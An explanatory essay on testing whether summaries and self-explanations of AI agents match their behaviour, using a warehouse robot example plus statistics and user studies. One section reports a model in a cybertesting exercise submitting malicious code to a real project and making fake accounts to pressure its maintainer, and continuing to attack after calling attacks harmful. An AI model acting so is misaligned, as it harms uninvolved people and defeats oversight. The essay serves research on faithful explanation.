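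Attributions can miss how two conditions combine. The warehouse robot drives past people only when someone is near *and* its battery is at the lowest level. A list that marks both facts as important doesn't show whether either alone would be enough. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests this problem on a small decision model, using 55 cases with planted rules. Some cases needed two trigger words together, while others needed only one word out of two or three. Model judges that were given a separate score for each word confused the two kinds of rule. Adding a sign that showed how pairs of words worked together raised one judge's correct predictions from 44 to 54 out of 55, and another's from 41 to 53. A third judge improved only slightly and a fourth not at all. The planted rules were also much tidier than most learned behaviour.

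### Judges that don't need the explanation

Model judges are cheap enough to use for thousands of predictions, but they can often do the task themselves. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of programs that classify text, for example by identifying someone's profession from a short biography. It chose test cases so that the program was right in half of them. A judge that ignored the program and always gave the right answer would therefore score 50%.

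On several datasets, judges scored above 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the possible answers. To do so, they must have reproduced at least 40% of the program's mistakes without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Adding explanations usually changed their scores little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method linked "dentist" to teeth and dental qualifications. Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the person being a dentist. Both methods received the same average score.

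Replacing the professions with labels such as "Class_0" stops a judge from answering directly, but creates another loophole. The researchers wrote a worthless explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for, and it beat every real method they tested.

Poché and colleagues found that explanations made more difference when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and they don't claim that judges never use explanations. Their objection is strongest against studies that report only a judge's score with an explanation. Mayne and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the judge's score without one. Subtraction can't correct for an explanation that improves the judge's own grasp of the task, so swapping explanations between models is a useful check. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases in which the program is wrong, using several judges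 and including a worthless explanation for comparison.

### Training the description and the behaviour to agree

If a model's description of its behaviour is inaccurate, developers can try to change either the description or the behaviour. Pres and colleagues' method, Self-CTRL, does this through reinforcement learning. The model answers a general question, such as how it handles requests that elicit hate speech, and separately responds to a specific request of that kind. A judge then scores whether the description fits the response. In explanation training, the model learns to write descriptions that score higher, while its behaviour stays roughly the same. In behaviour training, it learns to give responses that fit its descriptions.

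The researchers first tried explanation training on a task where they could calculate the right answer. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, then asked it for each coin's probability of heads. It could produce realistic flips even for coins whose bias it described badly. After explanation training, the R² between its stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64 on coins left out of that training, where 1 is a perfect match.

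They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to explain its rules for refusing requests. To test a rule, another model read it and wrote new requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% afterwards. After training, it still complied with 99% of the requests that its rules allowed.

Behaviour training mainly made the model safer. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Behaviour training didn't make the descriptions informative, as a judge who read them predicted refusals less accurately than one without them. Combining behaviour and explanation training gave a normalised gain of 66%, compared with 81% for explanation training alone, and reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 3.5%.

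The main difficulty was that models tended to settle on vague rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response and predict nothing. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific conditions and used a jury of model judges with conflicting ethical views, because such judges are likely to disagree about a vague rule. The training data also have to include requests on both sides of the rule. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused so few requests that its descriptions of when it would refuse went largely untested. The researchers also expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

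### Long tasks

All these results concern single answers, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, and its context changes with each one. Mayne and colleagues say that even moving from two-way choices to free text is an open problem, so we can't infer from their figures how well an agent would describe its behaviour halfway through a long task.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its cybersecurity safeguards were off, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting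 it. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

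After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. Yet even with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they had answered, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models.

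Mythos 5 was asked directly for its judgement of the attack, not for a prediction of what it would do next. Its answers therefore didn't misdescribe its own conduct, but anyone who took them as a forecast would have been badly wrong. The refund agent's manager could make the same mistake after asking the agent whether it is acceptable to pay a refund without checking the order. The agent might correctly answer no and then pay the refund without checking.

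Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't reliably have exposed the danger either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too.

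The same set-up could test real forecasts. The manager could save the refund agent's state partway through a task, ask one copy what it will do next, and let other copies continue from that point with simulated payments. If the agent predicts that it will check the order but 6 copies in 100 pay without checking, the manager knows how far to trust its description in that situation.

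## Checking the summary against the policy

The manager could compare a forecast about refunds with what the agent then does. The same comparison works for summaries of other policies, and an engineer should make it before anyone relies on the summary.

### Claims that can fail

The check has five steps:

1. Rewrite the account as claims of the form "in these situations, the agent does this".
2. Choose the situations to test, and decide what result would be good enough.
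3. Run the agent in those situations and record what it does.
4. Count the situations where the claims match the agent's actions, where they don't, and where the account makes no claim.
5. Examine the mismatches and report what they have in common.

An engineer should define the terms in the colleague's sentence before testing it. "Low" might mean battery levels 1 and 2, and "goes to charge" might mean any move that shortens the route to the dock. If the engineer chooses the definitions afterwards, they can be loose enough to make almost any sentence pass.

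Some claims about an agent can't be proved wrong, however their terms are defined. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed claims that researchers had based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a game-playing agent. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is hard to imagine an experiment that could refute that claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend specifying what the agent responds to, what it has learned about that thing and what it does as a result.

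Terra and colleagues, whose system answers questions about mobile phone antennas and other agents, automated much of this check. They reasoned that people who read "I do this when throughput is low" will expect the same action whenever throughput is low, so their program turns each answer into rules. If the same condition appears under two actions, the program picks the action the agent took more often. If a state meets none of the conditions, it uses the nearest condition. In the spacecraft game LunarLander, about 17% of states met none of the conditions on average. The program still produces an action for these states, but someone reading the text couldn't tell what the agent would do, so engineers should report them separately.

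### The weights decide the verdict

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the account and the policy give the same action. A more general version gives each state *s* a weight *w*(*s*):

weighted agreement = total weight of the states where they match ÷ total weight of all states tested

If all the weights are equal, this is the share of states in which the account is right. If *w*(*s*) is the share of running time the agent spends in *s*, this is the chance that the account is right at a randomly chosen moment.

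Suppose the warehouse robot spends 0.1% of its running time in the 200 states where the colleague's sentence is wrong. The same sentence then gets four different scores:

| States counted | Agreement | Who might need this figure |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000, equally | 95% | An engineer checking how much of the policy table the sentence reproduces |
| All 4,000, by running time | 99.9% | The planner estimating deliveries |
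| The 2,000 with a person near, equally | 90% | A safety officer deciding which situations to investigate |
| The 200 with a person near and the battery at its lowest level | 0% | The worker facing a robot with a red battery light |

The company could truthfully advertise the sentence as 99.9% accurate. But the other 0.1% is about 29 seconds of an eight-hour shift, during which the robot keeps driving with somebody nearby.

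The weights should therefore depend on the decision the user has to make. For the planner, weighting by running time is about right. For the worker, an error's weight should also depend on the harm it could do. He could be injured if he wrongly expects the robot to stop, whereas the opposite mistake would delay him by a few seconds. The engineer should choose the weights before seeing the results, to avoid being tempted to pick the ones that give 99.9%.

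A high score may also be easy to achieve. If someone is near the robot for 2% of its running time, the summary "it takes no notice of people" is right 98.1% of the time, even though it is wrong in 1,800 states. An engineer should compare the summary being checked with a crude one like this, as Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without an explanation.

If a policy chooses actions at random, the engineer should compare action probabilities instead of single actions. For an agent that turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4, the summary "it turns left" gives the likelier action but will be wrong 40% of the time. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) recommends that a surrogate match both the original's action probabilities and its performance, even if a different surrogate of the same type would perform better.

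### Following the account instead of the policy

Agreement treats each state separately, although one mistake can put an agent in a situation it can't recover from. An engineer can measure this by letting the account choose the actions:

loss = average reward from the policy − average reward from following the account

Terra and colleagues compared the reward earned by their antenna agent with the reward earned by rules summarizing its policy. The agent earned 11.08 over 20 steps. Rules that agreed with it in 70% of recorded states earned 10.88, but rules that agreed in 80% earned only 10.10. The rules did badly in LunarLander and the pole-balancing problem cart-pole, which Terra and colleagues attribute to a few wrong actions in critical states.

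Qian and colleagues, whose surrogates for LunarLander showed a similar mismatch, treat reward as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. This makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network with the surrogate, but less sense for judging an explanation, because two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. If a summary gave the wrong aisle for the warehouse robot but the right dock, a robot that followed it might lose no reward, but a picker who relied on it would end up in the real robot's way.

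Reward also reflects the designers' priorities, which may differ from the user's. If the robot followed the colleague's sentence, it would sometimes wait for someone and run out of power. According to the Q-values, waiting in cell 37 reduces the expected reward by 56. If this happened on one trip in a thousand, the average reward would fall by only about 0.06 per trip. That fall wouldn't include the danger to the worker, because a robot that followed the sentence would be safer for people than the real one.

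### Precision and coverage

An engineer can find out which part of a summary is wrong by scoring each claim separately. For a claim of the form "when condition *C* holds, the agent does *A*":

precision = states where *C* holds and the agent does *A* ÷ states where *C* holds

coverage = relevant states where *C* holds ⁠÷ all relevant states

If every state is relevant and "low" means levels 1 and 2, the colleague's sentence scores as follows:

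| Claim | States it applies to | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits if a person is near | 2,000 | 90% | 50% |
| If nobody is near and the battery is low, it goes to charge | 400 | 100% | 10% |
| Otherwise, it delivers | 1,600 | 100% | 40% |

All the errors are in the claim about waiting. The whole sentence has 100% coverage and 95% precision. In the more careful version, the colleague admits to not knowing what the robot does near people when the battery is at its lowest. That version has 95% coverage and 100% precision. Both versions give the right action in 3,800 states, so a single score that counts silence as an error is the same for both, even though the careful version is much safer for the worker.

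Precision here means agreement with the policy and not, as in the tests of SySLLM's summaries, with what experts had written.

### What a clean record can't rule out

Most policies have too many states to check one by one, so engineers run the agent for a number of episodes and watch what it does. If a fault appears in a share *p* of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance that *n* episodes all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 1 episode in 1,000, the chance that 50 episodes miss it is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. An engineer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

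The same formula gives an upper limit on the fault rate after a clean record. With a fault rate of 5.8%, 50 episodes would all be clean 5% of the time. Fifty clean episodes therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 6%:

| Clean episodes | Upper limit on the fault rate (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
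| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The summaries in *From Actions to Words* came from 50 episodes for each agent in small grids and five for each agent in the game Crafter. That may be enough to describe an agent's common habits, but not to show that it never does something. The colleague's 60 meetings, in which the robot waited every time, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to almost 5% even if they had been a random sample.

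Higher confidence requires more runs. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, calculates that it takes 90 episodes without an event to show at 99% confidence that the event's rate is below 5%, and 459 to show that it is below 1%. The audits used 96 episodes. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in each episode would not occur in any of the 96 episodes 38% of the time.

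Rare faults also become more likely to appear with repeated use. If a robot makes 200 trips a day and has a fault on 1 trip in 1,000, the chance of the fault appearing is 18% on any given day and 63% over five days.

How quickly the risk grows can depend on what carries over from one attempt to the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, these results are enough to show, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress instead, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

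These calculations all assume that test conditions match those in real use. Yanambaka Venkata et al. point out that their audit doesn't test this assumption. It failed in the colleague's 60 meetings because the battery was never at its lowest level, so another 3,000 meetings under the same conditions would have revealed nothing about the exception.

It is more useful to vary the conditions, for example by starting the simulator with a nearly flat battery and a person in the aisle. In an extreme example from *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a demonstration from the agent's usual starting position in a small gridworld had a fidelity score of 0, while random starting positions raised the score to about 0.35. Engineers should also test a summary on new runs, because it will tend to match the runs it was based on.

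### True statements that mislead

An account can mislead even when every statement in it is true. "The robot waits in 90% of the states with a person near" may be correct, but a worker may take it to mean that every meeting carries a 10% risk, when the robot actually always waits if its battery light is green and never waits if it is red. "The robot has never hit anyone" may be true only because people have jumped out of the way.

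The five authentic clips of the robot stopping for people have the same problem. The engineer therefore has to write down what people are likely to conclude and test those conclusions as well. For clips, a user model can generate the conclusions automatically. It also helps to tell viewers how the clips were chosen, because five picked from 1,000 meetings for the robot's good behavior are much weaker evidence than five picked at random.

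### Plausible reasons

A summary that also gives reasons for the agent's actions needs another check, because it can match every action and still give the wrong reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who relies on such an explanation of a program's prediction that someone will reoffend.

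They argue that people's opinions can't establish faithfulness, since anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

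Testing a reason usually means changing the supposed cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents playing Pong can appear to follow the ball when they are relying on the opponent's behaviour. As long as the opponent's paddle moves with the ball, the summary "it follows the ball" will predict the agent's moves well, however many games the engineer watches. Moving the opponent independently of the ball would show which of the two the agent relies on.

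Researchers have often skipped this kind of experiment. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps, of which 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations themselves by changing the state of the game:

- In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the gap, the highlighting became stronger or weaker depending on where it was.
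- In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the displayed number made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the type of change, but barely altered the highlighting. The maps therefore couldn't show how the agent was using the score.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to be highlighted more when they were close. Measurements found almost no relationship between the highlighting and the distance.

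Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. Their Breakout test measured what the map highlighted, not where the agent sent the ball, so it shows that the map was poor evidence for the claim about gaps but not that the claim was false.

Another common test, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical. If the explanation is right, the agent's performance should drop sharply, while removing the same number of unimportant ones should make little difference. The results need care when the inputs are images, because blurring or masking part of a screen can produce a picture that would never occur in the game. The agent's reaction to such a picture may be poor evidence of how it normally plays.

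Specific reasons are easier to test than vague ones but aren't necessarily more accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluated language models trained to explain their own behaviour. Many of the models' confident, specific statements about what would have changed their answers were wrong. The explanations helped weaker models predict the answers but misled stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues got better results from models' explanations, possibly because they used different tasks.

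*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats aiming for plausible explanations as an ethical issue, because being convincing is the explainer's goal, not a quality of the explanation. A company that explains the warehouse robot's behavior with whichever reason most reassures its staff is choosing that reason for its own benefit.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness practically unattainable. They suggest measuring it by degree, including separately for different kinds of input, so that people can use an explanation where it is reliable. The same approach suits fidelity. Telling the worker that the summary is right in every state where the battery is above its lowest level is more useful than saying it is 95% right.

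### When a summary expires

Retraining can change an agent's policy in any state, so every claim in a summary needs testing again afterwards. Veronese and colleagues, who extracted logical rules from agents in a simulated warehouse, suggest tracking how often each rule matches the agent's behaviour at successive points in its training. An engineer could do the same for each sentence of a summary whenever the agent is updated. For an agent built on a language model, an update includes any change to its instructions or tools.

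Conditions can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the robot's batteries wear out, and the share of running time it spends in the 200 exceptional states rises from 0.1% to 2%. Agreement over all states is still 95%, but agreement weighted by running time falls from 99.9% to 98%. If the company fits a sensor with a longer range, the robot's table stays the same, but "a person is near" now covers people who are farther away.

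Even a change that makes the task easier is a reason to test the summary again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports that agents often fail on simplified versions of their games, even though people play those versions at least as well as the originals. A summary based on the original game could therefore be badly wrong about how the agent plays the simpler one.

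### What to disclose

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier review that is also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask researchers to describe concretely what their methods make possible. They warn in particular against presenting correlations as causes. For a summary, this means telling readers what it is based on. An evidence note for the warehouse robot might look like this:

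| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Policy 4.2, tested on 3 March |
| Situations tested | All 4,000 states, and 300 simulated trips that started on a low battery |
| Result | The robot waits in all 1,800 states where a person is near and the battery is above its lowest level |
| Known exceptions | It drives on in the 200 states where a person is near and the battery is at its lowest level |
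| Result from sampling | It never ran out of power in the 300 trips, so the rate in such trips is probably below 1% (95% confidence) |
| Basis for any reasons | The robot's Q-values |
| Not tested | Whether the sensor detects people reliably, and how the robot behaves on a wet floor |
| Test again after | Retraining, or a change of sensor, battery type or floor layout |

The note separates the claims about waiting, which the engineer checked in every state, from the claim about running out of power, which depends on a sample and on how realistic the simulator is. If the engineer had been able to test the waiting rule only on a sample of meetings, the note would need to give the size of the sample and how the engineer chose it. The exception also has to appear in the summary, since the worker may never read the note.

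## Testing what users have understood

Checking a summary against the policy doesn't show what users will conclude from it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found that people misread even exact descriptions. The study showed 62 people sets of rules for one team's plans in a game of capture the flag, and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The rules were written as logical formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. People answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%, because half the sets of rules guaranteed a win. Many people accepted rules that allowed the team to lose, and people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those more familiar with formal logic tended to score higher, but also to be overconfident.

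Researchers seldom test explanations on users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search found only papers with a phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. In reinforcement learning, Milani and colleagues found user studies in 16 of the 74 papers they reviewed.

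### Designing a test

Here is how the warehouse company could test whether its summary tells workers when the robot will stop:

1. Fix the decision that the explanation is for. The worker has to decide whether to step in front of the robot.
2. Choose a task that resembles this decision and has a known right answer. Workers could look at pictures of the robot approaching and say whether it will stop. The policy table supplies the answers.
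3. Assign people at random to three groups. One reads the summary, one gets no explanation, and one reads an empty explanation, such as "The robot uses its sensors and its training to choose the best action in every situation."
4. Ask about situations that the explanation didn't show.
5. Record how sure people are of each answer, as a percentage.
6. Compare the groups' accuracy and confidence, and report the dangerous situations separately.

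The group with no explanation shows how well people can guess. If the robot stops in 18 of 20 pictures, a worker who assumes that robots always stop will score 90% without reading anything, so the company should use equal numbers of pictures with red and green battery lights. The group with the empty explanation shows how much of any change comes from simply having something to read.

The test should use new situations because people can remember an example without being able to apply it. Lage and colleagues, for instance, asked for predictions only in states that their summaries had left out. The test should also match the conditions of use. A worker in the aisle won't have the summary, so the company should take it away before testing, and ideally test again a week later.

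### Choosing the task

Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks with objectively right answers or measurable results. For the warehouse robot, the main ones might look like this:

| Task | Example question | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it wait or move? | Whether people can apply the explanation to one moment | The agent's longer-term aims. Answers may also be easy to guess |
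| Identify the goal | Is it trying to deliver quickly or to save power? | Whether people understand what the behaviour as a whole achieves | What the agent will do in a particular situation |
| Predict the next sub-goal | Is it heading for the dock or the delivery point? | Whether people can follow the next handful of actions | Sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to decide what counts as right |
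| Say what would change the action | What would have to be different for it to wait? | Whether people know the conditions behind a choice | How often those conditions occur. The smallest sufficient change can also be expensive to compute |
| Work with the agent | How many orders do the picker and robot complete in an hour? | The practical benefit | Whether understanding produced it, since a team can do well without an explanation |
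| Time the answers | How long does each answer take? | Roughly how much effort the explanation demands | Whether the answers are right. Times also vary a lot for other reasons |

The worker needs the next-action task, and the picker needs the sub-goal and teamwork tasks. For the picker, Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as when the two block each other or try to do the same job. A buyer could instead choose the better of two agents, as participants did in the Pac-Man experiments with HIGHLIGHTS.

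A prediction task can't test an explanation that contains the answer. For example, asking users to predict the agent's next action can't test the explanation "It will now move north", and asking them to identify its goal can't test an explanation that states the goal. An explanation that nearly gives the answer away has an unfair advantage, as the reward charts did when Septon and colleagues asked people which rewards an agent preferred.

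People can also predict an agent equally well with two kinds of explanation but make better decisions with one of them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated program that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained each judgement either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. The 183 people asked to predict its judgements were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In a separate experiment, 65 people judged the meals themselves with the program's advice and explanations. When the advice was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, which most of them preferred.

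Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict what a program will do must study its explanation, while people making their own decision can ignore it. This problem is smaller for the worker in the aisle, whose decision is mostly a prediction, than for the supervisor. A test for the supervisor should include the actual choice of whether to leave the robot alone. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that asking participants to think aloud makes them pay more attention than they normally would, so it is better to interview a separate group this way.

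### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested the goal task with 100 people. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then the ghosts the pills make edible, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible.

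Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. A question presented an explanation of what one agent was doing in one situation and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end of each set of four, how well the explanation had helped them understand the goal. The table combines answers marked "confident" and "very confident":

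| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

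People did clearly better than guessing for all four goals only with the videos. With videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with at most nine with any other explanation.

The videos probably did best because a goal becomes visible only over many moves. Ms. Pac-Man might turn left to reach a dot or to escape a ghost, and the next few seconds usually show which. Even so, viewers confused goals that lead to similar play. They identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69% of the time, but the dot-eater only 41% of the time. When they got the dot-eater wrong, they usually thought it was hunting pills and ghosts.

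The reward charts helped people recognise only one agent, the one trying to lose a life. They identified it 51% of the time, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards, and did little better than chance on the rest. With the next-action sentences, people did best on the agent trying to survive (47%), but this was partly because they tended to guess "survive", which they chose in 144 of 400 answers.

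With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues' explanation is that a map helps only if the viewer and the network treat the same things as important for the same goal. A highlighted ghost might be something to chase, avoid or run into, and viewers tend to assume whichever makes sense to them. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and the overall score of 22.5% is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that the maps may have been useless rather than harmful.

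The task favoured the videos, since saliency maps and next-action sentences are meant to explain single decisions. The results therefore don't show that videos would be best for predicting whether a robot will stop. The study also had no group without an explanation. The next-action sentences come close to serving as one, and Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such sentences as a baseline. Towers and colleagues add that four questions per explanation were too few, that they should have checked people's attention throughout, and that some participants found the instructions confusing.

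More worryingly, only 38% of the 859 confident answers people gave across all four explanations were right. With the videos, more confident answers were more accurate, rising from 31% right for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action sentences, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

People's ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to how accurately they answered. They thought they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the reward charts lowest, but the charts came second for accuracy. Time was not a reliable measure either, because right and wrong answers took about equally long for three of the four explanations.

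### Explanations that say nothing

If people can't judge how well they have understood an explanation, they may be just as satisfied with an empty one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this by comparing "placebic" explanations, which sound informative but add nothing, with "actionable" ones, which give people something they can use.

One study recruited 189 people online to decide when fictional Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension, at any age from 62 to 70, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group of 63 got no explanation. Another got placebic explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The last group learned the reason, for example that someone who will live a long time should claim later because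 the monthly payments will be higher. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without help, and earned more for more accurate answers.

| Explanation | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had received actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had received placebic ones (*p* = 0.0025) and earned significantly larger bonuses. They also earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had received no explanation, but their errors were only about four months smaller on average, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Without the placebic group, the study would have provided much weaker evidence that the content of the explanations mattered. Including a group that received no explanation also made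 it possible to show that placebic explanations didn't help, since the errors of those two groups were equivalent to within half a year.

The actionable and placebic groups were about equally satisfied with the program that explained the answers, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have distinguished reasons from restatements.

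In the survey, people who agreed that the explanations had given them useful insight tended to make smaller errors (*r* = −0.32), whereas satisfaction with the program was unrelated to errors. But participants saw their error and bonus after every test case, before they filled in the survey, so they may have been rating their own success. To test whether people can judge their own understanding, a study would need to ask them before they see their results.

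*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with language models standing in for readers. More text raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy. This is only indirect evidence about people, especially as Poché and colleagues found that such models can often do the task without the explanation.

### What satisfaction and preference can show

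Many studies rely on satisfaction questionnaires. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), which introduced a widely used one, defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. Users can feel this even when an explanation is empty, so a high score isn't evidence that they understand. Neither is a preference for one kind of explanation. Most participants in *From Actions to Words* preferred text to video clips but were no better at identifying agents from it. Studies that measured only satisfaction or preference may have found good explanations, but confirming this would require tests of what users understood.

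Ratings can also hide large differences in how well people decide. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), 280 people corrected the moves of an agent in a grid game, and the program then offered a new policy that could be better or worse than the old one. Some participants saw the two policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Others saw them on a random board or on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group read only that the agent had changed.

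When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the most contrasting board chose the better policy 73% of the time, compared with 42% for those who saw the familiar board. The two groups had almost identical average satisfaction (4.90 and 4.98), and people who saw the familiar board were more likely to say the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent.

At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play another round, with a bonus that depended on the score. This decision is similar to the supervisor's about the warehouse robot. Among people who had seen the most contrasting boards, those who handed over control had significantly better agents than those who kept it. There was no significant difference in the other groups. A trust questionnaire would have shown how many people were willing to let the agent play, but not whether they were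 right to do so.

The best argument for ratings is that an explanation can't help people who refuse to use it. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to rely more on objective tests, but they still recommend asking for opinions, partly because opinions may indicate whether people will adopt an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, provides some evidence for this. People who trusted the system more followed its advice more often (*r* = 0.43) and used its explanations slightly more often (*r* = 0.26). But following advice is good only when the advice is right, and the second correlation accounts for only 7% of the variation in how often people used the explanations.

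Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, make a stronger case by asking specifically how predictable people find a system. Their six-item questionnaire includes statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They tested it on 200 people who used a program that classifies the sentiment of text. People who found the program more predictable did predict it better, whereas those who trusted it more predicted it worse. Adding explanations, however, changed how predictable the program felt without changing how well people predicted it. When the program was made more random, people's predictions got worse, but they found it just as predictable. The questionnaire may therefore help to identify which users understand a system, but it can't establish that an explanation improved their understanding.

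Schuff and colleagues also cite research in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. A teacher who looked only at the students' ratings would drop the better classes, but with only test scores, the teacher might not notice that students were about to stop attending. The warehouse company has a similar reason to collect both ratings and test scores. To find out whether staff will use the summary, though, it can count how many consult it after a month.

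### When confidence is too high

Suppose 20 shift supervisors read a summary of the warehouse robot. Each then looks at a simulated schedule, picks ten hours when they would leave the robot unattended, and says how sure they are that it won't do anything they would have stopped. On average they are 80% sure, but they are right only 55% of the time, so 90 of the 200 hours go wrong instead of the 40 they expected.

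Whether this gap matters depends on the costs. Leaving the robot alone might save €10 of a supervisor's time per hour, while an hour that goes wrong costs €30. If *p* is the chance of a good hour, leaving the robot alone is then worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × 30 < 10, so *p* must be above 67%.

| | Chance of a good hour | Saving per hour | Average loss per hour | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
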